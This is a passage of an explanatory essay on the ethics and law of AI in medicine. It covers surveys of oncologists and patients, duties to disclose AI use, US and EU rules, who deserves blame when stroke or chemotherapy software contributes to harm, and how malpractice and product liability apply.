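Hantel, Walsh and colleagues (2024), in *Perspectives of Oncologists on the Ethical Implications of Using Artificial Intelligence*, asked American oncologists about many of these questions. They mailed surveys to a random sample between November 2022 and July 2023, and 204 (52.7%) replied. ChatGPT was released two weeks after the survey began, so few respondents can have had much experience with language models.

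Of the 204 oncologists, 84.8% said that oncologists must be able to explain an AI decision model before it is used in the clinic, but only 23.0% said that patients must be able to explain it too. Yet 81.4% thought patients should consent to the use of AI in treatment decisions, compared with 56.4% for diagnosis. Oncologists may see treatment as the point where the patient's values come in, which would explain this gap, but Hantel and colleagues didn't ask for their reasons.

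The survey also described a case in which an FDA-approved model recommended a different regimen from the one the oncologist had planned. The most common response, from 36.8% of oncologists, was to present both regimens and let the patient decide. Among those who thought patients didn't need to be able to explain the model, 34.5% chose this response. Hantel and colleagues call such answers paradoxical because these oncologists would ask a patient to choose between two recommendations without expecting her to understand how the model arrived at one of them.

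A patient can reasonably choose between regimens that differ in side effects, but not when the dispute is about the evidence, so the paradox is real only in the second case. Oncologists at academic hospitals were more willing than other oncologists both to follow the AI and to leave the decision to the patient.

Of the respondents, 90.7% held developers responsible for medico-legal problems caused by AI, while 47.1% thought physicians shared the responsibility and 43.1% thought hospitals did. These are opinions, and courts may assign responsibility differently. Although 76.5% agreed that oncologists should protect patients from biased AI, only 27.9% felt able to judge whether a model's data represented the right people.

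Patients seem fairly comfortable with AI in cancer care, depending on the task. *Patients’ Attitudes and Beliefs Toward Artificial Intelligence Use in Cancer Care* reports a survey of 330 cancer patients in late 2024, most of them in treatment. About 80% were comfortable with AI in screening and 70% with AI that assists in diagnosis. The general public is warier. Mello, Char and Xu, writing in *JAMA* in 2025, cite surveys in which 60% of American adults said they would be uncomfortable if their doctor relied on AI, and 63% said it was very true that they would want to be notified of its use.

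The two surveys don't contradict each other, because people can be comfortable with AI and still want to be told when it is used. Neither survey can establish that doctors have a duty to tell them. A doctor may not be obliged to tell patients everything they want to know, and may owe them information they never thought to ask for.

### Whether doctors have to tell

Asking a patient to consent to the use of AI is more demanding than telling her it was used, because it lets her refuse. The strictest position requires both whenever AI is used. Its supporters argue that a person is entitled to know what shapes decisions about her body, and that many people would think differently about a recommendation if they knew a program had contributed to it.

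That position is hard to apply because hospitals use software everywhere. Machines have interpreted heart tracings for decades, and nobody asks patients to consent to that. A patient who had to approve every program involved in her care would soon sign without reading and miss the one disclosure that mattered.

Some would therefore require disclosure only when AI decides without a human, or when it adds a material risk, one that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant. Mello, Char and Xu similarly would have hospitals consider how much physical harm a tool could do and whether the patient could do anything useful with the information. A program that schedules appointments would meet neither criterion for disclosure, while one that picks a chemotherapy regimen would meet both, because a wrong choice could seriously harm the patient, who can ask for another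 opinion.

Others see no special duty to tell patients that AI was used. They argue that an oncologist doesn't tell patients which textbook she read or which colleague she asked, and that she owes them the options, the risks and her reasons whether or not a program was involved. This fits what Gundersen and Bærøe call the ordinary evidence model, in which a doctor treats an AI's output like any other test result or study. Gundersen and Bærøe reject that model, partly because a doctor can't properly account for a result if she can't see how it was produced. Joshua Hatherley also argues against a duty to disclose, although he defended interpretable AI earlier. He warns that requiring disclosure could let hospitals avoid accountability by pointing out that the patient knew.

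The comparison with a textbook works for a clot detector but not for a program like Watson. A textbook gives the survival figures and leaves the doctor and patient to weigh them, whereas a program that outputs "chemotherapy recommended" has already done some of the weighing. The patient needs to know that, just as she would if a committee had set the cut-off. On this view, the oncologist should say something like "the program recommends chemotherapy to anyone who would gain 3 points or more, and you may see it differently", which gives the violinist much more information than a form stating that AI contributed to her care.

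A disclosure can also be wrong. A doctor at a Florida hospital that used Watson told STAT's reporters that staff described it to patients as "a worldwide consultation", but the patients were getting the preferences of a few doctors in New York. Telling them about the AI would satisfy most disclosure rules, yet the hospital's description gave them a false idea of whose opinion they were hearing.

### The patient who cannot be asked

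A stroke patient may arrive unconscious or unable to speak or understand speech, sometimes with no relative present. If doctors needed her consent before software read her scan, they could not use the software on the patients it is meant for. Supporters of universal consent usually make an exception for emergencies, as the law does for treatment itself, and rely on what most people would want.

Even when she can answer, asking takes time. At the rate in the pooled trial data cited earlier, one patient in 240 would lose her independence because of a five-minute conversation about AI. A refusal would also be awkward to respect, because in many hospitals the scanner automatically sends its images to the software before anyone could ask.

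Disclosure isn't clearly required here under the middle position. A doctor reviews the alert, a specialist decides on thrombectomy, and a false alarm mostly just takes up some of the specialist's time. The risk is greater in a small hospital at night, where the doctor may take the absence of an alert as proof that the artery is open. But a patient who learns this at two in the morning can't act on it, whereas the hospital can make sure that someone else reads the scan.

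The duty to tell her afterwards remains. Once she has recovered enough, or a relative has arrived, a doctor can mention in a sentence that software helped to read the scan. Telling her then loses no brain tissue to delay, and it lets her ask questions or complain. If the software missed the clot and treatment came late as a result, the case for telling her is much stronger, because doctors have an ordinary duty to be honest with patients about errors in their care. A hospital can also inform the public in advance, on its website and in its waiting rooms, though few people read such notices and a stroke patient will not have had the chance.

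None of these excuses applies to the chemotherapy decision, because the patient can speak, has days to think, and can refuse the program's advice without losing anything else.

### Disclosure laws

Some American states have started to require disclosure. Texas Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis, including treatment recommendations based on the patient's record, provided that they review the results. They must also tell their patients that they use it. A broader Texas AI act, in force since January 2026, requires health care providers to disclose AI no later than the day the service or treatment begins or, in an emergency, as soon as reasonably possible. The wording leaves some doubt about whether this covers tools that only the doctor sees. If it does, a stroke team could treat a patient first and disclose the AI later, while an oncologist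 would have to disclose it by the day of the first dose. Neither law requires separate consent to the use of AI.

Under California's narrower rule, in force since January 2025, clinics and hospitals that use generative AI to write to patients about their health must say so and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. The law therefore doesn't require an oncologist to mention that a language model drafted her letter recommending a regimen, provided she reads it before it goes out. This rule puts the middle position into law, but it relies on human review more than the experiments on automation bias would justify.

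The EU AI Act requires organisations to inform people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. This duty, like the right to an explanation, does not cover most medical devices. From December 2027, European banks will have to tell customers when AI helped to assess their loan applications, but the Act will not require hospitals to tell patients when AI helped to choose their chemotherapy.

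## Who is morally responsible for an AI-assisted decision

If a patient learns that software helped decide a treatment that failed, he will probably ask whose fault it was. In nearly every hospital a doctor made the final decision, so the doctor is the obvious person to blame. Many philosophers think this is unfair, and some think there may be nobody to blame. These views are easier to judge against a single invented case.

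At two in the morning, a 68-year-old man arrives at a small hospital with a weak right arm and slurred speech. Nobody there at that hour can reliably read an angiogram. The doctor on call examines him, orders the scans and estimates a 20% chance of a large vessel occlusion. The stroke software raises no alert. She looks through the images, sees nothing wrong, ticks a box agreeing with the software, and admits him to a ward instead of transferring him. At eight, a radiologist finds a blocked artery on the angiogram. By then, most of the brain tissue that thrombectomy could have saved has died, and the man never lives independently again.

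The hospital's inquiry also finds that staff were not told in their training session about a warning in the developer's manual. The manual says the software misses more clots towards the far end of the artery, where this one was. The inquiry finds too that the regulator had authorised the software to speed up alerts, on condition that a competent clinician still read every scan.

### What "responsible" can mean

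Being responsible for a harm can mean having caused it, deserving blame for it, owing the people affected an account of what happened, or having a duty to put things right. Putting things right might involve an apology, compensation or a change that prevents a repeat.

Someone can be responsible in one of these senses but not another. A driver whose brakes fail without warning causes an injury but doesn't deserve blame. A medical director who started work the week after the missed occlusion had no part in it, but she owes the family an account because she now runs the service that failed them. The hospital may owe the man help even if nobody who works there did anything wrong. The software is responsible only in the sense that it helped cause the harm.

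Blame is the hardest of these to justify. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (2020) gives the two usual conditions for it, which go back to Aristotle. The person must have had control over what she did and understood well enough what she was doing and what was likely to follow. Loss of control is no excuse if her own recklessness caused it, and neither is ignorance that came from negligence.

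*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) treats the same two conditions as jointly sufficient for moral responsibility. To deserve blame, though, a person must also have done something wrong. A surgeon who knows about a risk and controls whether to take it can be right to take it, even if the patient dies.

### Who was to blame for the missed occlusion

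The doctor on call had some control, because she could have phoned the thrombectomy centre and sent the images. Whether she should have known to do so depends on what she found at the bedside. With the accuracy assumed earlier, the lack of an alert divides her odds by nine:

odds without an alert = 1/4 × 0.10/0.90 = 1/36

That is a chance of about 3% (1 in 37), well below the 10% at which a call became worthwhile in the earlier example. So she acted reasonably, and the man was unlucky.

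Suppose instead that he couldn't speak at all and his eyes had turned to one side, both signs of a large clot, and that she had estimated the chance of one at 70% at the bedside. As in the earlier example, the chance would still have been 21% after the software gave no alert, and she would deserve blame for not calling. With this software, the dividing line for blame is a bedside estimate of 50%.

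In both versions, her one mistake was to tell the next shift, by ticking the box, that somebody had checked the scan. She can't read an angiogram, so her agreement with the software meant very little.

The hospital could have known that the software misses about one in ten clots and that nobody on duty at night would catch those, even though it could not have known that this man's clot would be one of them. It also had far more control than the doctor did, since it decided the rota, the training and whether to pay a radiologist elsewhere to read scans overnight. If it could have afforded overnight reading and didn't arrange it, the managers who made that decision deserve more blame than the doctor does. If they asked for the money and a health authority refused, some of the blame moves to the authority.

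The developer chose the score at which the software sends an alert and knew where the software performs badly. Putting the warning in the manual counts only slightly in the developer's favour, because a manual is a poor way to warn a doctor during a night shift. The developer could have made the screen say "No alert: this software misses about 1 occlusion in 10" instead of leaving it blank. If the developer had hidden the weakness, it would deserve much more blame, and the hospital would have a good excuse.

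The regulator is furthest from the patient's care, but it made its approval conditional on a competent reader being available, and many small hospitals are known to have none at night. A regulator that sets a condition it knows hospitals can't meet has some control over the result and can foresee it.

### The same question when there was a week to check

In another hypothetical case, an oncologist uses a program that recommends chemotherapy regimens. Unlike the on-call doctor using the stroke software, she has a week to decide. Her patient is a 58-year-old woman with breast cancer who had a lymphoma at 20, which another hospital treated with an anthracycline. These drugs damage the heart more as the total lifetime dose rises. The program has access only to the present hospital's records and recommends another anthracycline. The oncologist agrees, and the woman develops heart failure.

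The oncologist meets both conditions for blame. She was free to choose another regimen, and she could have learned about the lymphoma by asking the patient. Anyone who prescribes an anthracycline ought to ask, so her ignorance was negligent. The developer may also deserve blame if it failed to say that the program can't access other hospitals' records. The developer's blame wouldn't reduce hers, because blame isn't a fixed amount that people divide between them.

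Having a week doesn't help an oncologist catch every kind of error. *Diffused responsibility* (Bleher and Braun, 2022) describes a system that runs as intended and is used correctly, but treats some group of patients badly because of its historical data. An oncologist could ask about earlier illnesses, find the trial behind the regimen and take the case to her tumour board without discovering this. The problem would show up only in the results of many patients. The developer or a large hospital group should have known about it, because they can collect those results and a single oncologist can't.

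A patient can also be harmed when nobody has made an error. Suppose the woman never had a lymphoma, the regimen carries a 2% risk of serious heart damage, and she suffers that damage. If the oncologist explained the risk and she accepted it, nobody deserves blame, although the oncologist still owes her an explanation and good care. In *Towards meaningful human control*, Braun, Hummel and colleagues want clinicians and patients to deliberate together about the risks that remain even when the evidence for a system is strong. That conversation changes who is responsible for what, because the woman chose to run the risk. But she accepted only the known risk of a drug, not a flaw in the data that nobody mentioned to her, and the man with the stroke had no chance to accept any risk.

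### The responsibility-gap argument

In both cases so far, somebody could have done better. The more difficult situation is one in which everybody behaved well. Imagine that the small hospital had taught its doctors when to call, the developer had tested the software properly and displayed its limits, and the man with the 20% estimate still lost his independence. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn can leave harms for which nobody deserves blame, and named this a "responsibility gap". Lang and colleagues reduce his argument to two premises and a conclusion:

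1. Machines that learn and adjust their own behaviour are very hard, and sometimes impossible, for people to control and predict.
2. A person can be morally responsible for what a machine does only if she can sufficiently control and predict it.
3. So nobody is responsible for what such a machine does when people can't sufficiently control or predict it.

This conclusion becomes a problem when combined with two further claims, that the machine can't be responsible itself and that someone seems to deserve blame for the harm. Without the second claim, the harm would simply be a misfortune, like a lightning strike.

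Robert Sparrow reached a similar conclusion about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are surrendering, and asked who was to blame. The programmers can't predict what a weapon that makes its own choices will do, and they may have warned the army about its limits. The commanding officer didn't choose the target. Punishing the machine makes no sense because it can't suffer. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

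Medicine differs from war in this respect. Patients die of known complications even when everyone does their job well, and few people would forbid an operation just because nobody will be to blame for those deaths. If the small hospital gave up its software, its night doctor would have only the bedside examination to rely on, and more patients would probably miss their chance of a thrombectomy.

Matthias's claim about prediction is also weaker for a stroke tool than for the machines he had in mind, which keep learning during use. The network in a typical detector stays fixed between updates. Its developer can't say which clot it will miss next, but can say roughly how many it will miss in every hundred. If that rate is too high, the people who accepted it deserve blame. Otherwise, the harm from a missed clot is like a known side effect of a drug, and it is no longer obvious that anyone should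 be blamed.

Lang and colleagues reject this kind of reply because it assumes that meeting an accepted standard makes the harm morally acceptable. They compare it to allowing a factory to deliver up to 2.5% defective goods. They are right that a standard can be too low, but then the people who set it have done something wrong, so there is again no gap in responsibility.

In their own, more troubling example, a radiologist suspects that a tumour is malignant. An AI that is demonstrably more accurate than he is, and has proved him wrong before, confidently diagnoses it as benign. He defers to the AI, with what looks like good reason, and doesn't recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant and the patient dies. She would have had the biopsy if he had never used the AI.

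Ezio Di Nucci, who defended Watson against McDougall, holds that whoever delegates a task keeps the responsibility for the result, so a hospital that lets a program draw lots for scarce treatment is as responsible as if its staff had thrown darts at a board. Lang and colleagues answer that the radiologist used the machine to decide what to do, rather than deciding first and leaving the execution to it.

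That is a fair distinction, but the radiologist may have made an ordinary mistake. The AI's answer should have lowered his estimate of the chance of cancer, but not to zero. If the chance was still high enough to justify a biopsy, he should have recommended one, just as the doctor on call should phone the thrombectomy centre when her estimate stays above 10%. The gap exists only where deferring to the AI was right and the patient died anyway.

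### Does anything remain to fill?

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap. A Cambridge University Press chapter, *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), also argues that autonomous AI doesn't cause one. Tigard thinks that people who see a gap understand responsibility too narrowly. As Bleher and Braun summarise his view, we often hold people responsible in complicated situations where they had no direct control. For example, a dog's owner is held responsible for the damage it does, even if nobody could have foreseen it.

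This answer works well for two of the senses of responsibility in the case of the missed occlusion. The hospital installed the software and benefits from it, so it owes the family an account and the man help, even if no one could have predicted the miss. The answer works less well for blame, because we make a dog's owner pay for the damage but think badly of him only if he knew the dog was dangerous or took no care. Tigard's answer still gives the man someone to turn to, which may matter more to him than having someone to blame.

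Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that the debate had lumped together four problems: gaps in blame, in people's ability to explain their own decisions to one another, in what public bodies can explain to citizens, and in people's awareness of their duty to prevent harm. The table applies these gaps to the stroke case and gives examples of what might help.

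| Gap | In the stroke case | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Blame | Everyone followed sensible rules and the man was still harmed | Agreeing beforehand what each party must do, so that a failure is recognisable |
| Explaining one's own decision | The doctor can say only that the software is usually right | Telling her how often it misses clots and when to call |
| Public account | The hospital doesn't know how many clots its night service misses | Counting missed occlusions and publishing the number |
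| Duty to prevent harm | Developer, hospital and doctor each assume that someone else reads the scan | Naming the person who reads it |

The list is useful because a remedy for one gap can leave the others open. If a compensation fund paid the man, the public would still learn nothing about the night service. Even a program that explained its outputs perfectly wouldn't make anyone check them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose "meaningful human control" as a general remedy. A system should respond to the reasons that matter to the people it affects, and at least one person involved in its design or use should understand both what it can do and her own responsibility for it. In the stroke case, nobody who was awake at two in the morning understood both.

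Bleher and Braun think the usual difficulty is that responsibility is spread among too many people. They borrow the term "diffusion of responsibility" from social psychology, where it explains why a crowd of bystanders may fail to help an injured person. Hospitals had this problem before AI. In Germany, the attending doctor, the head of department and the hospital may each be responsible for a bad result, depending on their contracts. AI adds developers, suppliers and even the patients whose records were used to train the system.

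Bleher and Braun's main example is a "digital tumor board" for breast cancer. A neural network trained on doctors' earlier decisions scores radiation, drug treatment and surgery for a new patient and displays similar past cases. Bleher and Braun ask whether it is fair to hold only the doctor accountable if the system recommends surgery for a woman who is too ill for it, and the doctor has doubts but follows the recommendation because the system has always been right. In their view, a responsibility gap results from managing the diffusion of responsibility badly. They propose giving people ways to monitor the system, involving patients and staff in its design, and setting up procedures for errors and complaints, which might include sharing the financial risk.

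This describes the missed occlusion well. The regulator relied on a competent reader, the developer on the manual, the hospital on the doctor, and the doctor on the software. It also suggests, though Bleher and Braun don't spell this out, that if gaps come from bad management, whoever should have managed the arrangement deserves the blame, and here that is mainly the hospital.

John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that responsibility gaps can be welcome in decisions where every option involves a serious moral loss. If two stroke patients needed the only ambulance, a doctor might be glad not to bear full responsibility for choosing between them. The missed occlusion didn't involve such a choice, because asking someone else to look at the scan would have wronged nobody.

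### Taking responsibility in advance

Lang and colleagues accept that responsibility gaps exist and propose that people fill them voluntarily. They draw on Danaher's work and on Maximilian Kiener, who argues that a person can take on responsibility by saying so, somewhat as people take on an obligation by making a promise. Under the proposal, developers would take responsibility for anticipating where the system will fail and for correcting it afterwards. Hospitals and their staff would take responsibility for explaining its recommendations to patients and for answering for the harm.

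Lang and colleagues give two reasons why blameless people should take responsibility. First, everyone involved knew that the system was opaque and would sometimes be wrong, and they chose to use it anyway. Second, people who insist on their innocence may grow careless, so that developers stop worrying about patients and doctors approve whatever the system recommends. They call taking responsibility "forced supererogation", Shlomo Cohen's term for a situation in which a person must either do more than duty requires or do something wrong for which she isn't to blame. In their example, the radiologist tells the patient that he relied on technology that rarely makes mistakes, that this caused grave harm, and that he is sorry.

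In the stroke case, an agreement like this would have been valuable before the hospital switched on the software. The hospital could have promised to review every missed occlusion and support the patients affected, and the developer could have promised to investigate each miss. Even without knowing which weights caused the error, the developer can add the missed scan to its training examples, retrain the network and test whether it now finds more clots at the far end of the artery. Lang and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic about correction when they write that nobody can find out why a black box made an error or instruct it not to repeat it.

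A promise can create a duty to explain or to pay, but it can't make someone deserve blame or supply an explanation that nobody has. A doctor who takes responsibility for trusting the software still can't tell the family why it missed the clot. Relying on companies to volunteer is also risky, since the company least willing to take responsibility may be the one whose product needs it most. A hospital could refuse to buy the software unless the developer accepts these duties in the contract.

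### How the nearest person gets the blame

After an accident, people tend to blame whoever was closest to it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term for a person who has limited control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. She named it after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, but says a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of its human operator.

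One of her cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and water drained away. Workers had also left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators had to infer the amount of cooling water from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

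Newspapers blamed human error within two weeks. The operators had made mistakes, as Elish acknowledges, but the managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running, and the designers had built a control room that gave the operators misleading information. A presidential commission described failures throughout the organisation but still wrote that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor, "except for human failures".

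An inquiry into the missed occlusion could easily blame the doctor in the same way, because the software's log contains the doctor's name, the time and a tick beside "I agree", but nothing about the empty radiology desk or the warning that the training session left out.

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, apply a similar idea to medicine. A heat sink draws unwanted heat out of a machine, and they fear that doctors will draw legal liability away from the people who designed, approved and installed an AI. The doctor has no part in producing the AI's recommendation, but she is held responsible for what happens when she follows it. Lawton, who leads clinical AI for a group of hospitals in Bradford, declares as a competing interest that he could become a liability sink himself.

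Besides facing legal consequences, doctors involved in serious errors can suffer depression, post-traumatic stress and worse, even when the organisation was at fault. Lawton and colleagues point out that many cope by learning from what happened, which is harder if nobody can explain why the AI was wrong. They expect doctors to conclude that they shouldn't use the AI.

Their remedy is to have the program predict the effects of each treatment, instead of recommending one, and leave the choice to the doctor and patient. This would suit the chemotherapy decision, because the oncologist would again make a choice that she understands and can fairly be held responsible for. It would do little for the doctor on call, who has no one to read the scan.

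Software companies encourage the pattern by insisting that their products only inform decisions, which clinicians make. Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, call the resulting position "imbalanced and unjust", because a program that influences a doctor's judgment contributes to the decision.

### Knowing when to trust the AI

Shefali Patil, Christopher Myers and Yemeng Lu-Myers examined what this position demands of doctors in *Calibrating AI Reliance*, a short article in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025. Hospitals expect doctors to use AI to reduce errors and to know when to override it, but doctors often cannot tell good advice from bad. The article calls this expectation "an immense, almost superhuman, burden", according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025).

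A doctor can also expect criticism whether or not she follows the AI. In Texas McCombs' *Guiding Doctors in the Age of AI*, Patil explains that a doctor who ignored the AI before a mistake will have to say why, while one who followed it will take the blame because the machine can't. Yet the hospital, not the doctor, chose the system. Patil thinks the public makes this worse by crediting doctors with extraordinary mental and moral powers. In Texas McCombs' *Who's to Blame When AI Makes a Medical Error?* (2025), Myers compares the demand on doctors to asking pilots to design their aircraft while flying them. Mondaq's *doctors bots and the buck* reports that Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors, describes the same dilemma.

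The article also predicts that the pressure will cause burnout and further errors, which is plausible but less certain. Patil says the prediction extends general research on anxious decision-makers to doctors, so it isn't yet a finding about doctors who use AI.

The stroke figures show how unreasonable the demand is. In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, 820 produced no alert, and 10 of those had an occlusion. A doctor who can't read an angiogram can't pick out those 10, and if she phoned a specialist about every scan without an alert, she would make 82 calls for each clot found. But she can follow a rule of calling whenever the bedside signs make a large clot more likely than not, whatever the software does. She would still miss some clots, but she wouldn't deserve blame for them.

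Only the hospital can replace the impossible demand with a reasonable rule, because writing one requires knowing how often the software is wrong there. The article's proposals also depend on hospitals, which would provide checklists, track results and share them with doctors, and let doctors practise on simulated cases.

### Why patients may still need a named doctor

Many people in medicine oppose reducing doctors' responsibility, although the arguments about crumple zones could suggest doing so. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (2026) argues that a doctor can't transfer her accountability to an AI, because an AI is not a moral agent. It doesn't understand moral norms or act consciously, and it can't take responsibility. *Beyond diagnostic accuracy* (2026) concludes that ultimate responsibility must stay with health professionals and their institutions, whatever the technology can do. Advisory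 Board (2026) reported that John Whyte, the chief executive of the AMA, said in August 2026 that "physicians have to be in the loop".

Naming a responsible doctor protects patients in two ways. The man's family can ask her what happened, which is much easier than finding the right person at a software company. She may also take more care if she knows they will ask. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (2026) describes the danger that doctors who feel less personally accountable will examine the AI's recommendations less critically. If the hospital told the doctor on call that the developer would be held responsible for any missed clot, she might also examine the patient less carefully.

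The first of these benefits is more certain than the second. Accountability can make a doctor try harder, but trying harder won't help her see a clot in an angiogram she can't read, and the evidence on automation bias gives little reason to expect that it would keep her from trusting the software too much. If AI alone became better at some decisions than doctors who use it, as predicted in the *JAMA* essay that Medical Economics reported on, keeping a doctor in charge so that patients had someone to blame would harm other patients.

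The doctor on call can owe the family an honest account of that night even if she is not to blame for what happened. Verdict's *The Physician's Conundrum* holds that doctors must accept responsibility for their decisions, and suggests that clinical trials of a system would give them firmer ethical ground for following it. With such evidence and a rule for when to call, the doctor could tell the family what she relied on and why, instead of only that the software gave no alert.

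Her account also can't be the only one, because she doesn't know why nobody reads scans at night or why the training left out the warning. A named manager should answer for both, and someone at the developer should answer for the blank screen. Fewer people need to answer for the chemotherapy case. The oncologist had a week, could have asked about the lymphoma, and chose the drug, so the oncologist, whom the patient would naturally ask, also deserves most of the blame.

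## Who is legally liable when an AI-assisted decision harms a patient

Liability, the legal duty to compensate someone for harm, doesn't always follow moral blame. A hospital may have to pay for an employee's mistake even if its managers did nothing wrong, and a careless doctor may owe nothing if her patient would have been just as ill with careful treatment. Courts have decided very few cases about medical AI, so lawyers mostly work from the rules courts developed for human mistakes and faulty goods.

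A patient can try to sue the doctor, the hospital or the company that made the software. What the patient must prove depends on whom they sue and where.

### Suing the doctor

A claim against a doctor is usually for negligence. The patient must show that the doctor owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused their injury. The duty is rarely in dispute, because doctors owe it to everyone they treat.

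A court decides whether she breached it by comparing what she did with the standard of care, the conduct the law expects of a reasonably competent doctor in the circumstances. An English doctor generally meets this standard if a responsible body of doctors would have done the same and their opinion is logical. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) explain in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* that American courts traditionally asked what doctors customarily do, but some now ask what a reasonable doctor would do. An American jury chooses between experts hired by each side, while a German court appoints an independent expert whose opinion is often decisive, according to Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*.

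Following a software recommendation doesn't automatically protect a doctor from liability. The oncologist who never asked about her patient's lymphoma would struggle to defend herself, because a competent oncologist asks about earlier chemotherapy whether or not she uses software.

Even when the breach is clear, the patient may fail to prove that it caused his injury. English courts ask whether proper care would more likely than not have prevented the injury. In DEFUSE-3, the trial of late thrombectomy, 45% of patients became independent after the procedure and 17% without it. Suppose hospitals negligently fail to offer it to 100 such patients. Of these, 83 lose their independence, but thrombectomy would have preserved it for only about 28. The chance that any one of the 83 lost his independence because of the negligence is therefore about 34% (28 ÷ 83).

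A man in that position could prove negligence and still receive nothing for his lost independence. His claim would be stronger if his own scan showed unusually good prospects, or if he could show that treatment would have left him less disabled. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), the UK's highest court refused to compensate a man whose doctor's delay had cut his chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. Many American states let patients claim for the lost chance itself.

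The same kind of arithmetic can help a patient. Suppose a second course of anthracycline raises a woman's risk of heart failure from 2% to 20%. Of 100 women like her who receive it, 20 develop heart failure, and 18 of those would not have developed it otherwise. If she develops heart failure, the chance that the drug caused it is 90%.

Neither calculation requires anyone to know why the software gave its output. The review *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* warns that opacity makes it harder to establish what caused an error. This is a greater obstacle in a claim against the developer than in one against the doctor, where the court needs to know what a competent doctor would have done with the output, and another doctor can testify to that.

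A doctor can also be negligent in what she tells her patient. Since *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), UK doctors have had to explain material risks and reasonable alternatives. Suppose the violinist's oncologist passed on "chemotherapy recommended" without mentioning numbness or the option of declining. If the violinist then lost the feeling in her fingertips, she could sue, even though the program's estimate was correct and the drug was a standard choice. She would have to show that she would have refused the drug if she had known.

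### Suing the hospital

Hospitals generally have to pay for the negligence of their employees. In England, a patient normally sues the NHS trust that runs the hospital, and a scheme administered by NHS Resolution, a public body, pays the compensation. The doctor in the missed-occlusion case would not pay the man herself, though her professional regulator could investigate her. Doctors who practise privately have more financial reason to fear becoming "liability sinks". Many doctors in American hospitals are independent contractors, and the hospital may argue that it isn't responsible for them.

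A hospital can also be liable for its own failures, such as buying unsuitable equipment or not training staff to use it. These failures may be easier to prove than a doctor's negligence, because the hospital keeps documents. Suppose it bought a clot detector on condition that a competent clinician read every scan. If its rota shows that no such clinician worked at night, the patient could prove the hospital's failure without knowing anything about the neural network. He would still have to show that an earlier transfer would probably have saved his independence.

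### Suing the developer

A developer can be negligent too, for instance by testing its software carelessly or concealing a known weakness. But *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 article on the UK and Ireland, reports that courts had so far seemed reluctant to hold developers liable for AI in health care.

A patient can also seek compensation through product liability. This liability is strict, meaning that the maker of a defective product must compensate the people the product injures even if the maker took all reasonable care. The patient still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

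A wrong output isn't necessarily a defect. If a developer tells hospitals that its clot detector misses one occlusion in ten, it can argue that they should have expected some missed clots. American law divides defects into manufacturing errors, dangerous designs and inadequate warnings. Copies of a program are normally identical, so most claims about AI would concern its design or warnings.

American courts often require a patient who claims that a product was badly designed to prove that a safer design was practical. A patient is unlikely to be able to propose better weights for a neural network, but he could argue that the screen should have displayed how often the software misses clots. A claim that the manufacturer failed to warn of a risk is difficult for a different reason. American manufacturers can usually meet their duty by warning the doctor instead of the patient, so a clear manual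 may be enough even if the hospital never passed the warning on to its staff.

Software may not count as a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. Judges in England and Wales have held that it does not, according to Mondaq. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a legal panel, takes the view that the Act does apply to AI built into a product, such as a smart fridge. On that reasoning, the Act would cover a clot detector that came inside a scanner but not the same program bought separately, so a patient's rights would depend on how the hospital bought it.

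### Following or rejecting unusual advice

In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (*JAMA*, 2019), the law professors Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen worked out when an American doctor would probably be liable for a decision made with AI. Their answer depended on whether the AI recommended standard care, whether its advice was right for the patient, and whether the doctor followed it.

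| AI's advice | Right for the patient? | Doctor | Result | Doctor probably liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | Follows | No injury | No |
| Standard | Yes | Rejects | Injury | Yes |
| Standard | No | Follows | Injury | No |
| Standard | No | Rejects | No injury | No |
| Unusual | Yes | Follows | No injury | No |
| Unusual | Yes | Rejects | Injury | No |
| Unusual | No | Follows | Injury | Yes |
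| Unusual | No | Rejects | No injury | No |

Four of the eight combinations involve no injury, so nobody has a reason to sue. In the other four, the doctor is probably liable only in the two where she departed from standard care, whatever the AI advised. A doctor who wanted above all to avoid being sued would use AI only to confirm what she already planned to do.

Protecting doctors from liability when they follow standard care could harm patients. Suppose a well-tested program recommends an unusual dose for 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. If the doctor always follows it, 20 patients come to harm and could sue successfully. If she always gives the standard dose, 80 come to harm and none could sue successfully. She would be legally safer making the choice that injures 60 more people. If nobody has tested the program, though, the same rule protects patients from experiments.

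Liability changes if relying on AI becomes part of the standard of care, a possibility that Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) also raises. A doctor could then be liable for rejecting unusual AI advice that was right, and might have a defence for following unusual advice that was wrong. A hospital might also have to explain why it doesn't use AI.
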